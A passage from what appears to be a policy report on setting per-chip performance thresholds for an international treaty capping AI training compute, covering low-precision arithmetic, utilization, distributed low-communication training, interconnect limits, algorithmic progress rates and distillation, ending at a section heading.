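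Pedersen and colleagues report an even smaller gain. A run on 6,144 GB200s mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic over about 30 days, with some periods in 16-bit only while engineers looked for faults. Each chip ran at roughly the same speed in both modes. In the same study, large 4-bit multiplications ran about 3.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, so something other than multiplication was evidently holding the run back. Better software may remove that limit.

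Parts of a model that have to stay in a wider format also reduce the gain. If a share f of the operations runs in 16-bit and the rest in 4-bit, the combined peak speed is

1 / (f / 16-bit speed + (1 − f) / 4-bit speed)

For a chip rated at 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit and 10,000 in 4-bit, leaving a tenth of the operations in 16-bit lowers the peak to about 7,700. Leaving half in 16-bit lowers it to 4,000, only 1.6 times the 16-bit speed.

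#### Whether 4-bit training preserves quality

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) tested NVIDIA's 4-bit format by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training that narrowed when the run switched to 16-bit near the end. Scores on most tests were comparable. The run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations formula, so 4-bit training has already worked at a scale close to the lowest proposed cap.

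*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several 4-bit training methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. Some layers had to stay in higher precision to recover the lost accuracy. Both studies used models much smaller than the largest current ones, so their results are better evidence for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP than for one of 10²⁷.

Loss of quality is therefore unlikely to keep a violator from using 4-bit arithmetic. Lack of hardware might prevent it, at least for now, because NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had 8-bit floating-point circuits only since the H100 generation and 4-bit ones only since Blackwell. Many of the older chips near a low threshold gain nothing from either format. Some new but weak chips do gain, since makers now build these modes into consumer hardware too. A treaty could account for this by rating each chip in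 every format it supports and using the fastest result.

### Full or measured utilization

A drafter can assume that chips work at full rated speed, as Shavit does and as the 730-day figure for 16 H100s implies, or use a measured value. Lowering U from 1 to the base case's 0.4 raises p* 2.5-fold at every cap. The table shows other choices of U, assuming 10,000 chips run for a year.

| U | Basis | p* at 10²⁴ FLOP (TFLOP/s) | p* at 10²⁶ FLOP (TFLOP/s) |
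|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full rated speed | 3.2 | 317 |
| 0.6 | A100s tested by Fernandez and colleagues | 5.3 | 529 |
| 0.4 | Base case | 7.9 | 793 |
| 0.25 | Average of the 608 jobs studied by Pedersen and colleagues | 13 | 1,270 |
| 0.14 | Beam, including lost time | 23 | 2,270 |

The threshold should be based on the best utilization a competent violator could achieve with a given kind of chip, rather than an average. On this evidence, that is about 0.6 for an A100 and somewhere between 0.4 and 0.55 for newer chips. At a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, U = 0.25 puts the threshold above the speed of an H100, so the treaty would exempt it. Yet 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, which several developers have matched or exceeded, would break that cap in a year.

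Assuming full utilization requires no data on each class of chip, so the parties have less to argue about, and better software can't make the assumption out of date. It also allows for 8-bit training, because even NVIDIA's fastest 8-bit result in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks, 1,233 TFLOP/s on a GB300, is little more than half of the chip's full 16-bit rating. On H100s, the same model ran at 368 TFLOP/s in 8-bit. At that rate, 16 chips would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with two years at their full 16-bit rating. A 4-bit run could in principle exceed a chip's full 16-bit rating, but it would have to sustain more than a quarter of the chip's 4-bit rating, and the mixed run on GB200s fell well short of that.

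How much extra hardware this caution brings under the treaty depends on the cap. At 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming full utilization gives a threshold of 317 TFLOP/s, just above an A100's rated speed, so the treaty would still cover only data-centre accelerators and perhaps a few of the fastest graphics cards. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the same assumption lowers the threshold from 7.9 to 3.2 TFLOP/s, which brings in a great deal of office hardware. Assuming U = 1 is therefore reasonable for a high cap, but for the lowest cap it makes more sense to use the best measured value for each class of chip and revise it as software improves.

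## What slow links and small memories cost

Nearly all the utilization figures so far come from data centres, where chips have large memories and fast links. Distribution efficiency, η, accounts for what chips lose without them, and the base case set it at 1. For weak chips the real value could be much lower. It is also harder to estimate than it was a few years ago, because researchers have learned to train large models with far less communication.

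### What chips send one another

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how every parameter should change, and update the model. The full list of changes is the gradient. Developers divide this work among chips in three main ways:

- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The copies average their gradients after every step so that they stay identical.
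- In tensor parallelism, several chips share one layer of the model. Each does part of the layer's matrix multiplication, and they have to combine their results before the next layer can start.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output, known as activations, to the chip with the next layers.

Large runs combine all three kinds of parallelism. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because chips must exchange data in every layer, so developers usually keep it inside one machine.

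The gradient has one number for each parameter, so for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, it takes up 200 GB. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats machines as one cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. Sending the gradient once takes 64 seconds at that speed and 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in data centres. Averaging takes about twice as long as sending the gradient once, because each participant has to receive about two numbers for every number in the gradient, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

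Memory sets a second requirement. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide the updates. This figure is an assumption, and some methods use less memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.6 TB, which is the combined memory of 20 chips with 80 GB each or 200 chips with 8 GB each.

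That model is about the size a violator of the lowest cap would want. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) follows a common rule that a compute budget trains the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

### Why weak chips lose more than their speed suggests

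The next table compares two imaginary clusters that each hold 50 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model. Both process 4 million tokens per step at a utilization of 0.4, and each layer of the model passes 10,000 numbers per token to the next.

| | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 weak chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip (TFLOP/s) | 990 | 10 |
| Memory of each chip | 80 GB | 8 GB |
| Link of each chip (gigabits per second) | 400 | 1 |
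| Chips holding one copy | 20 | 200 |
| Time to calculate one step | 6 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time to average gradients | 0.4 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time to receive activations | 0.06 seconds | 26 seconds |

These times are shorter than 64 seconds because each chip averages only the gradients of the layers it holds. The weak chips also take longer over each step, which leaves more time for messages. Even so, they communicate for 42 seconds for every 60 seconds of calculation, while the H100s communicate for less than half a second for every 6 seconds. Developers can avoid part of this delay by sending data while the chips calculate.

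Idle time in the pipeline is harder to avoid. The last chip has nothing to do until the first pieces of the batch have passed through all the others. If a pipeline has s stages and the developer splits the batch into m pieces, the idle share is

(s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

In the example, each copy processes 80,000 tokens per step, or 40 pieces of 2,000 tokens. With 200 stages, the weak chips would be idle 83 percent of the time. H100s can use the fast links inside each eight-chip machine to share layers, so a copy could run as a three-stage pipeline on three machines, and the chips would be idle only 5 percent of the time.

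A 200-stage pipeline also needs at least 200 layers, and a 72-billion-parameter model discussed below has only 80. The weak chips would therefore have to share layers as well, over links badly suited to it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time, but it needs at least 399 pieces for 200 stages and about twice the memory of an older schedule. They consider the extra memory negligible in large clusters, where memory is plentiful, but it would not be negligible on chips with 8 GB.

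Their paper also gives a more general reason why weak chips do badly. A matrix multiplication has three dimensions, so each chip's work is like a block whose volume is the number of operations and whose surface area is the amount of data the chip has to exchange. Dividing a cube into eight smaller cubes doubles the total surface area. So replacing one chip with eight chips an eighth as fast leaves the total speed unchanged but doubles the traffic. Replacing an H100 with 99 chips of 10 TFLOP/s raises the traffic about 4.6-fold.

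A violator could avoid most of this traffic by training a model small enough to fit on one chip, but a chip with 8 GB holds only about 500 million parameters. Training such a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 330 trillion tokens, 21 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The run would break the cap but produce a poor model for the amount of computing used.

### Synchronizing less often

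The calculation above assumes that the copies average their gradients after every step. In local SGD, each copy instead trains alone for H steps, and the developer then averages the copies' weights. This reduces traffic between copies by a factor of H, but the weights diverge between averaging rounds, which can make the final model worse.

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces that loss. After every H steps, each copy computes how far its parameters have moved since the last synchronization. The system averages these movements, treats the average as a gradient, and uses it to update a shared model with momentum, meaning that part of each update carries over into the next. Every copy then continues from the shared model. Averaging a 200 GB gradient over a 25-gigabit link takes 128 seconds, so with H at 30, synchronization takes about 4 seconds per step.

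Later versions send less data or hide the delay. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes one part of the model at a time while training continues. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes and saves the rest to add to the next round.

Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model across sites. Ordinary data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second to spend half the time calculating, while DiLoCo needed 0.7 when synchronizing every 300 steps (H = 300). To spend 95 percent of the time calculating, they needed 323.8 and 13.3 gigabits per second, respectively.

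These methods reduce only the traffic between copies of the model. Chips that share a copy must still exchange activations throughout every step. DiLoCo therefore helps most when each site has enough memory to hold a full copy and fast enough internal links to train it, and does little for 200 weak chips that share one copy.

### What the experiments found

Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, both with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo at H = 30. They compared loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Their results can be converted into values of η. In their data, loss falls as model size to the power 0.0953. Because they also gave larger models proportionally more tokens, compute grows with the square of model size, so loss falls as compute to the power 0.0477. A model whose loss is higher by a fraction x is therefore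 as good as one trained the ordinary way with this share of the compute:

η = (1 + x)^(−1/0.0477) ≈ (1 + x)⁻²¹

The table gives the change in loss, with the resulting η in brackets.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% (0.86) | +2.0% (0.66) | +3.9% (0.45) |
| 550 million | +0.2% (0.96) | +0.7% (0.86) | +1.7% (0.70) |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% (1.02) | +0.3% (0.94) | +1.1% (0.79) |
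| 10 billion | −0.19% (1.04) | +0.29% (0.94) | not tested |

Results get worse with more copies and better with larger models. With two copies, the larger DiLoCo models did slightly better than ordinary training. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, so the η values are approximate. The last entry for four copies would be 0.92 if it were calculated using only the results for 4 and 10 billion parameters, where loss falls more slowly.

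Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. This holds throughout the range where they tuned the settings carefully, up to 2.4 billion parameters. According to their fitted curves, DiLoCo with four copies of the model should overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, but its loss was still 0.18 percent higher at that size and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. The settings for these two sizes were extrapolated, so better tuning might close the gap, but a drafter shouldn't assume that the gap disappears with scale.

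Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, addressed a different weakness, that one slow or broken site holds up all the others. In their version, a central program collects updates from whichever copies of the model are ready and gives more weight to updates from copies that have processed more text. With eight copies of a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the average score on text tests was 69.8, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the score on image tests fell from 37.6 with eight copies to 33.6 with sixteen.

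In the same study's simulation of 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, but the team trained one model across two generations of Google's chips with little or no loss in quality. This suggests that, under the class-by-class test described earlier, a run could combine several exempt classes more efficiently than a drafter might hope. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, well below the 25 in the draft's cluster definition. Those chips would still count as one cluster, because the draft also covers chips that their owner networks for the same job.

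*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which participants who could join and leave freely trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet connections. Training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the lowest proposed cap. An average of 17 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which SparseLoCo had compressed by a factor of more than 146.

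Lidin and colleagues report a compute utilization of 94.5 percent, but this is the share of time the chips spent calculating, not the U in the formula. With the stated batch size and eight B200s per participant, the chips worked at about 24 percent of their rated speed during the 20 minutes. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and the system accepted 17 and discarded the rest, partly to guard against errors and cheating. A government running its own sites would have less need for such checks.

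The model's quality is harder to judge, because nobody trained a matching model in a single data centre. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 to Llama's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training methods, so the comparison shows only that the loss of quality was not severe.

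| Experiment | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Copies | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 | Loss 0.29% higher |
| Douillard and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 × 10²² | 8 | About equal |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 | No matched comparison |

#### Limits on data movement

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated a limit of about 10²⁸ FLOP for three-month training runs. This is ten times the highest proposed cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, so it doesn't affect p* for data-centre chips in one place. The fastest specialised links would raise the limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, the delay in each message would make a run impossible, however much bandwidth was available.

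Batch size is one of the main constraints in their model. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns in a step. The researchers expect that size to grow only as the sixth root of training compute, or equivalently the cube root of model size. Charles and colleagues later measured something close to this for ordinary training, where the best batch size grew as model size to the power 0.28. With four DiLoCo copies, however, the exponent was 0.51, and at 10 billion parameters the fitted curves give a best batch size more than four times that for ordinary training. If that trend continues, the limits are higher than the 2024 estimate. Larger batches would also shorten the idle time in long pipelines, so the 83 percent in the example above could be lower, even with weak chips.

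### A range for η

η is probably between about 0.75 and 0.95 for a handful of sites that can each hold a full copy. The lower figure multiplies the 0.79 that Charles and colleagues' results imply for eight copies by the 94.5 percent of time that Lidin and colleagues' chips spent calculating. The upper figure assumes no loss of quality. There are only models for larger numbers of small sites. Rahman calculates efficiencies from about 0.8 down to 0.15, mostly lower for larger runs, but most of that range extrapolates far beyond the largest published run.

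None of the experiments above tested weak chips that have to share each copy over slow links. In the worked example, idle time alone reduced η to about 0.17. Slow messages would lower it further, while larger batches and better schedules would raise it.

| Arrangement | η | p* at 10²⁴ FLOP (TFLOP/s) | p* at 10²⁶ FLOP (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-connected site | 1 | 7.9 | 793 |
| A few sites, each holding a full copy | 0.75 to 0.95 | 8.3 to 11 | 830 to 1,060 |
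| Many small sites (modelled) | 0.15 to 0.8 | 9.9 to 53 | 990 to 5,300 |
| Weak chips sharing each copy (worked example) | 0.17 | 47 | 4,700 |

The table keeps the number of chips at 10,000 in every row, which overstates p* in the lower rows. A state accepts a loss of efficiency because several sites can hold more chips than one. If it could use 100,000 chips at an η of 0.15, they would do as much as 15,000 chips in one hall, and p* for the lowest cap would fall to 5.3 TFLOP/s. A drafter should estimate N and η together, because combining a low η from a distributed run with a low N from a single building would set the threshold too high.

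### Whether to count on poor links

For a data-centre chip, varying η between 0.75 and 1 changes p* by at most a third, less than the factor of two that a drafter could tolerate. For office and home computers, the choice of η could decide whether the treaty covers them. If a state could use 10,000 desktops with 10 TFLOP/s graphics processors, a desktop would be below p* for the lowest cap if η were less than 0.79. If the state could use 100,000, η would have to be less than 0.079 for a desktop to be below p*.

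The argument for relying on slow links to limit training is that the successful experiments all used strong hardware. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each would have been a declared facility under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The published runs used no more than 20 copies, and quality fell as the number of copies rose. Nothing suggests that 10,000 desktops could do the same, and a treaty that covered them in case they could would burden many people. Always setting η = 1 would also ignore physical limits, because 8 GB of memory can't hold a large model whatever the software.

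The case against relying on η is that it depends on software, which will keep improving after the treaty is signed and the exempt chips are in people's homes and offices. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2024, used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much little more than a year later. Calculation took up 82 percent of INTELLECT-1's training time and 94.5 percent of Covenant-72B's, even though Covenant-72B is seven times as large. If a new method doubled η for some class of exempt chips, p* for that class would halve, and registering chips after their sale is much harder than registering them at the factory. The restrictions on AI research that Scher and colleagues propose would slow such improvements, but the threshold, already uncertain, would then depend on restrictions that are uncertain too.

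Slow links between sites are a poor reason to exempt hardware, because low-communication training was designed for that problem and has largely solved it for small numbers of sites. Splitting one copy of the model across hundreds of machines on an office network is a harder problem. On current evidence, a drafter could use an η of 0.8 to 1 for any chip whose ordinary machine or cluster can hold a full copy, and a lower value for chips that would have to split each copy across a general-purpose network.

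That may be enough to exempt desktops but not gaming cards. An RTX 4090 is rated at 165 TFLOP/s, so with N at 10,000 its η would have to be below 0.05 for it to be exempt under the lowest cap. It has 24 GB of memory, so 67 cards could hold the 100-billion-parameter model, a third of the number of 8 GB chips needed in the example. Nobody has published a measurement that would justify an η that low. The parties could obtain one by openly training a model on a few hundred of these cards, which would cost little compared with registering millions of them.

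### Memory and link speed as second criteria

Rahman recommends adding a memory threshold to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cluster's speed determines how long it takes to reach the cap, while its memory determines how large a model it can train on its own. Two clusters of equal speed can have very different amounts of memory, and one that can hold a full copy of a large model is much more useful in a distributed run than one that can't. Limiting both speed and memory would force a violator to train smaller models or to split each copy between sites, which causes the greatest losses.

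A drafter could apply the same idea to single chips, so that the treaty covers a chip only if it exceeds p* and also has a large memory or fast links. This would exclude the graphics cards in the earlier example, which a threshold based on speed alone covered even though they couldn't have broken the cap. The table gives the makers' figures for four chips and a typical value for a desktop.

| Chip | Memory | Chips needed to hold 100 billion parameters | Direct links between chips (gigabytes per second) |
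|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 900 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 20 | 600 |
| V100 | 32 GB | 50 | 300 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 67 | none |
| Desktop graphics processor | 8 GB | 200 | none |

Memory doesn't separate these chips cleanly. A 30 GB limit would cover the V100 and exempt the RTX 4090, but it would also exempt the 16 GB version of the V100 and cover NVIDIA's newest gaming card, which has 32 GB. Some high-end desktops let the graphics processor use more memory than an H100 has. The memory needed per parameter, now 16 bytes, could also fall, and a developer can move part of the training data out of the chip's memory while it isn't needed, as Lidin and colleagues did. A memory limit therefore needs the same regular review as the speed threshold.

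Link speed separates gaming cards from data-centre chips more clearly, because gaming cards lack the direct links that data-centre chips use. US export rules once included a limit on link speed. But fast links matter only while a copy of the model is too large for one chip. As memories grow, a single chip will be able to hold larger models, and with low-communication training it would need to exchange data only occasionally. If a treaty uses both criteria, it should exempt a fast chip only if its memory is small and its links are slow. Exempting it for either reason alone would leave out chips whose large memory makes up for slow links, or whose fast links make up for small memory.

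At sites that inspectors already monitor, a cap on bandwidth between machines could also prevent large training runs while letting owners serve customers. This is because training sends far more data between machines than running a finished model does, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They regard low-communication training as the main threat to this approach. Someone must also measure the traffic, so the cap can help inspectors monitor covered chips but gives no reason to exempt others.

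## How algorithmic progress lowers the threshold

All the thresholds so far assume that the cap stays constant. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The algorithmic progress rate, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Its effect on p* depends on what the parties want the cap to achieve.

If the treaty only prohibits training with more than a certain number of FLOP, better algorithms leave p* unchanged, because they don't make a chip perform more operations. The treaty would be no harder to verify, but it would permit more capable models as algorithms improved. At g = 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would give a model as good as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

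If the parties want to hold capability at a fixed level, the cap has to fall by a factor of g each year, and the threshold falls with it:

p*(t) = p*(0) / gᵗ

where t is the number of years since the parties set the cap. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the base case gave 793 TFLOP/s, and keeps the other inputs fixed (although slower progress would also make longer runs worthwhile). The lowest rate is the one Rahman assumes for a treaty that restricts research, and the others come from the estimates below.

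| g | Cap after 3 years (FLOP) | p* after 1 year (TFLOP/s) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 529 | 352 | 235 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 264 | 88 | 29 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 132 | 22 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²² | 50 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At g = 3, the threshold would fall below the speed of an A100 in ten months, an RTX 4090 gaming card in 17 months, and a 10 TFLOP/s office desktop in four years. It would fall to the desktop's speed in 19 months at g = 16 and in almost 11 years at g = 1.5.

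These dates assume no loss from slow links, which is unrealistic for desktops. Raising the threshold by a factor of k delays the date by ln k / ln g years. With the η of 0.17 from the worked example on weak chips, the threshold for desktops would be about six times higher, which would delay the date by only 1.6 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 6.

### Estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

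error = E + A / parametersᵅ + B / tokensᵝ

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent progress, *Algorithmic progress in language models* multiplies the parameters and the tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the model's year, so a newer model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more data. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so g is the product of the two growth factors. When the formula is fitted to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, the required compute halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 per year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training.

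Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test scores. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a developer gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

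Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have a large effect. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, g ranges from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a public index of model quality, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold, with weights chosen by judgment, partly to favour scores with many of these record-setting models. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

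Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and puts algorithmic progress at about 10 times a year, including gains from later stages of training.

| Source | What it measures | Period | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability, at the frontier | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
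| Epoch AI | Best guess, all stages of training | Recent years | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Compute to catch up with a score already reached | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |

(The 1.5–64 interval comes from a later recalculation with more data, which Epoch AI reports.)

Some estimates based on other evidence are close to the lowest rate in this table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another group's estimate of 3x a year, which was derived from the falling prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

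### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. The figure of 3 covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has since improved models a great deal. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger one, while MIRI includes them. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, so developers can catch up faster.

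MIRI's method also tends to overstate progress. It selects the model trained with the least compute at each score, so one underestimate of a model's compute can set the trend. At one score, the trend line for required compute fell 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections still stand. Newer models have had more training aimed at these particular tests, and many score well partly because they do more computing for each answer.

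The lower estimates have problems too. The formula behind the figure of 3 assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

The author and the critic ended up with similar forecasts of how little training compute a model would need by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author expected 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the critic 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which correspond to 20-fold and 13-fold reductions per year.

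Which rate a drafter should use depends on the treaty's purpose. MIRI distinguishes a treaty that keeps anyone from training a better model than existing ones, which might suit someone worried about jobs, from one that only has to prevent superintelligence. The catch-up rate is the right one for the first aim, because a violator can copy published methods and learn from existing models. A violator trying to build superintelligence has no better model to learn from. Distillation lets developers match an existing model with less compute, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't take them beyond it. A g of 3 to 10 therefore seems more suitable for a treaty against superintelligence, and 10 to 20 for one that freezes the frontier, though both ranges describe progress without a treaty.

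### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The decay formula applies the same g to every cap, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. The researchers tried to reproduce an earlier finding that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and removed innovations from small models one at a time to measure their effects. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for the rest contributed a further factor of less than ten.

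They then trained models of increasing size using the older LSTM architecture and the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In Epoch AI's reading of their data, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute of 2023 models, they could explain a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

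That might seem to favor a low cap, since a small run would gain less from each new idea. Based on the slope between those two measurements, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the Transformer's advantage about sevenfold. A similar innovation would save roughly seven times as much at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²⁴.

But the study's small runs used far less compute than any run a treaty would prohibit. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the lowest cap. The 3,360-fold gain applies at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is also well below that cap, and it depends on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude.

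Direct comparisons between models show rapid progress close to the lowest cap. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute (around 3 × 10²³ FLOP) and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. That improvement corresponds to a g of 2 to 5. MIRI compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, and outperformed it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited the older model and allowed the better one, not counting any compute Alibaba spent on larger models that helped to train it.

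The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over Transformers stays at about twofold. A violator starts from the best methods available when the treaty begins, and gains from applying known methods at larger scale wouldn't further lower the compute needed for a fixed capability. If most past progress came from such gains, g under a treaty could be well below 3.

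*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

With compute capped, better algorithms would stop helping once their quality exceeded the cap. But the same paper suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. Under a treaty, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work best just below the cap. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better data. I would not lower g for small runs on this evidence, but it is a good reason to distrust any forecast that extends the historical rate for ten years.

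### Shortcuts that act like a sudden fall in the cap

Yearly averages hide large jumps in algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They worry that such jumps would come without the warning a steady decline would give the parties. The table shows how several one-time gains would lower a threshold of 793 TFLOP/s if the parties wanted to hold capability fixed.

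| Change | Reduction in compute | p* afterwards (TFLOP/s) | Years of progress at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new architecture like the Transformer | 7.2-fold | 110 | 1.8 |
| Training models to reason before answering | about 10-fold | 79 | 2.1 |
| One post-training technique | 5- to 30-fold | 26 to 159 | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Distillation, in one early case | about 33-fold | 24 | 3.2 |

The last three reductions come from Epoch AI's review. A drafter shouldn't multiply them together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Recent estimates of g already include some of these gains.

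#### Further training of existing models

A violator who starts from a finished model needs no new pre-training. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers this case with a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP, which lowers p* tenfold. Of the four proposals with numerical limits, it is the only one that caps the compute used for further training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however much compute they use, and the other two proposals have no separate limit.

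A licence avoids a number that would soon be out of date, but a verifier can't calculate p* from a licence. No chip threshold could enforce the licence either, because some useful changes take very little compute. Neither approach deals with the many capable models that developers have already published, and registration can't solve this problem because anyone can store a copy.

#### Distillation

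DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its larger teacher model and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable if the teacher already exists when the treaty starts.

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts only processes that optimize a model's parameters, so on a literal reading the cap excludes the operations a teacher model uses to generate training text. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, would use 7.4 × 10²² FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training a 20-billion-parameter student on that text would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting both raises the total by about 60 percent, so if the cap is meant to reflect all the compute used to produce the student, it should include the compute used to generate the text. Even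 then, the student would take much less compute than a model of equal quality trained from scratch.

#### More computing per answer

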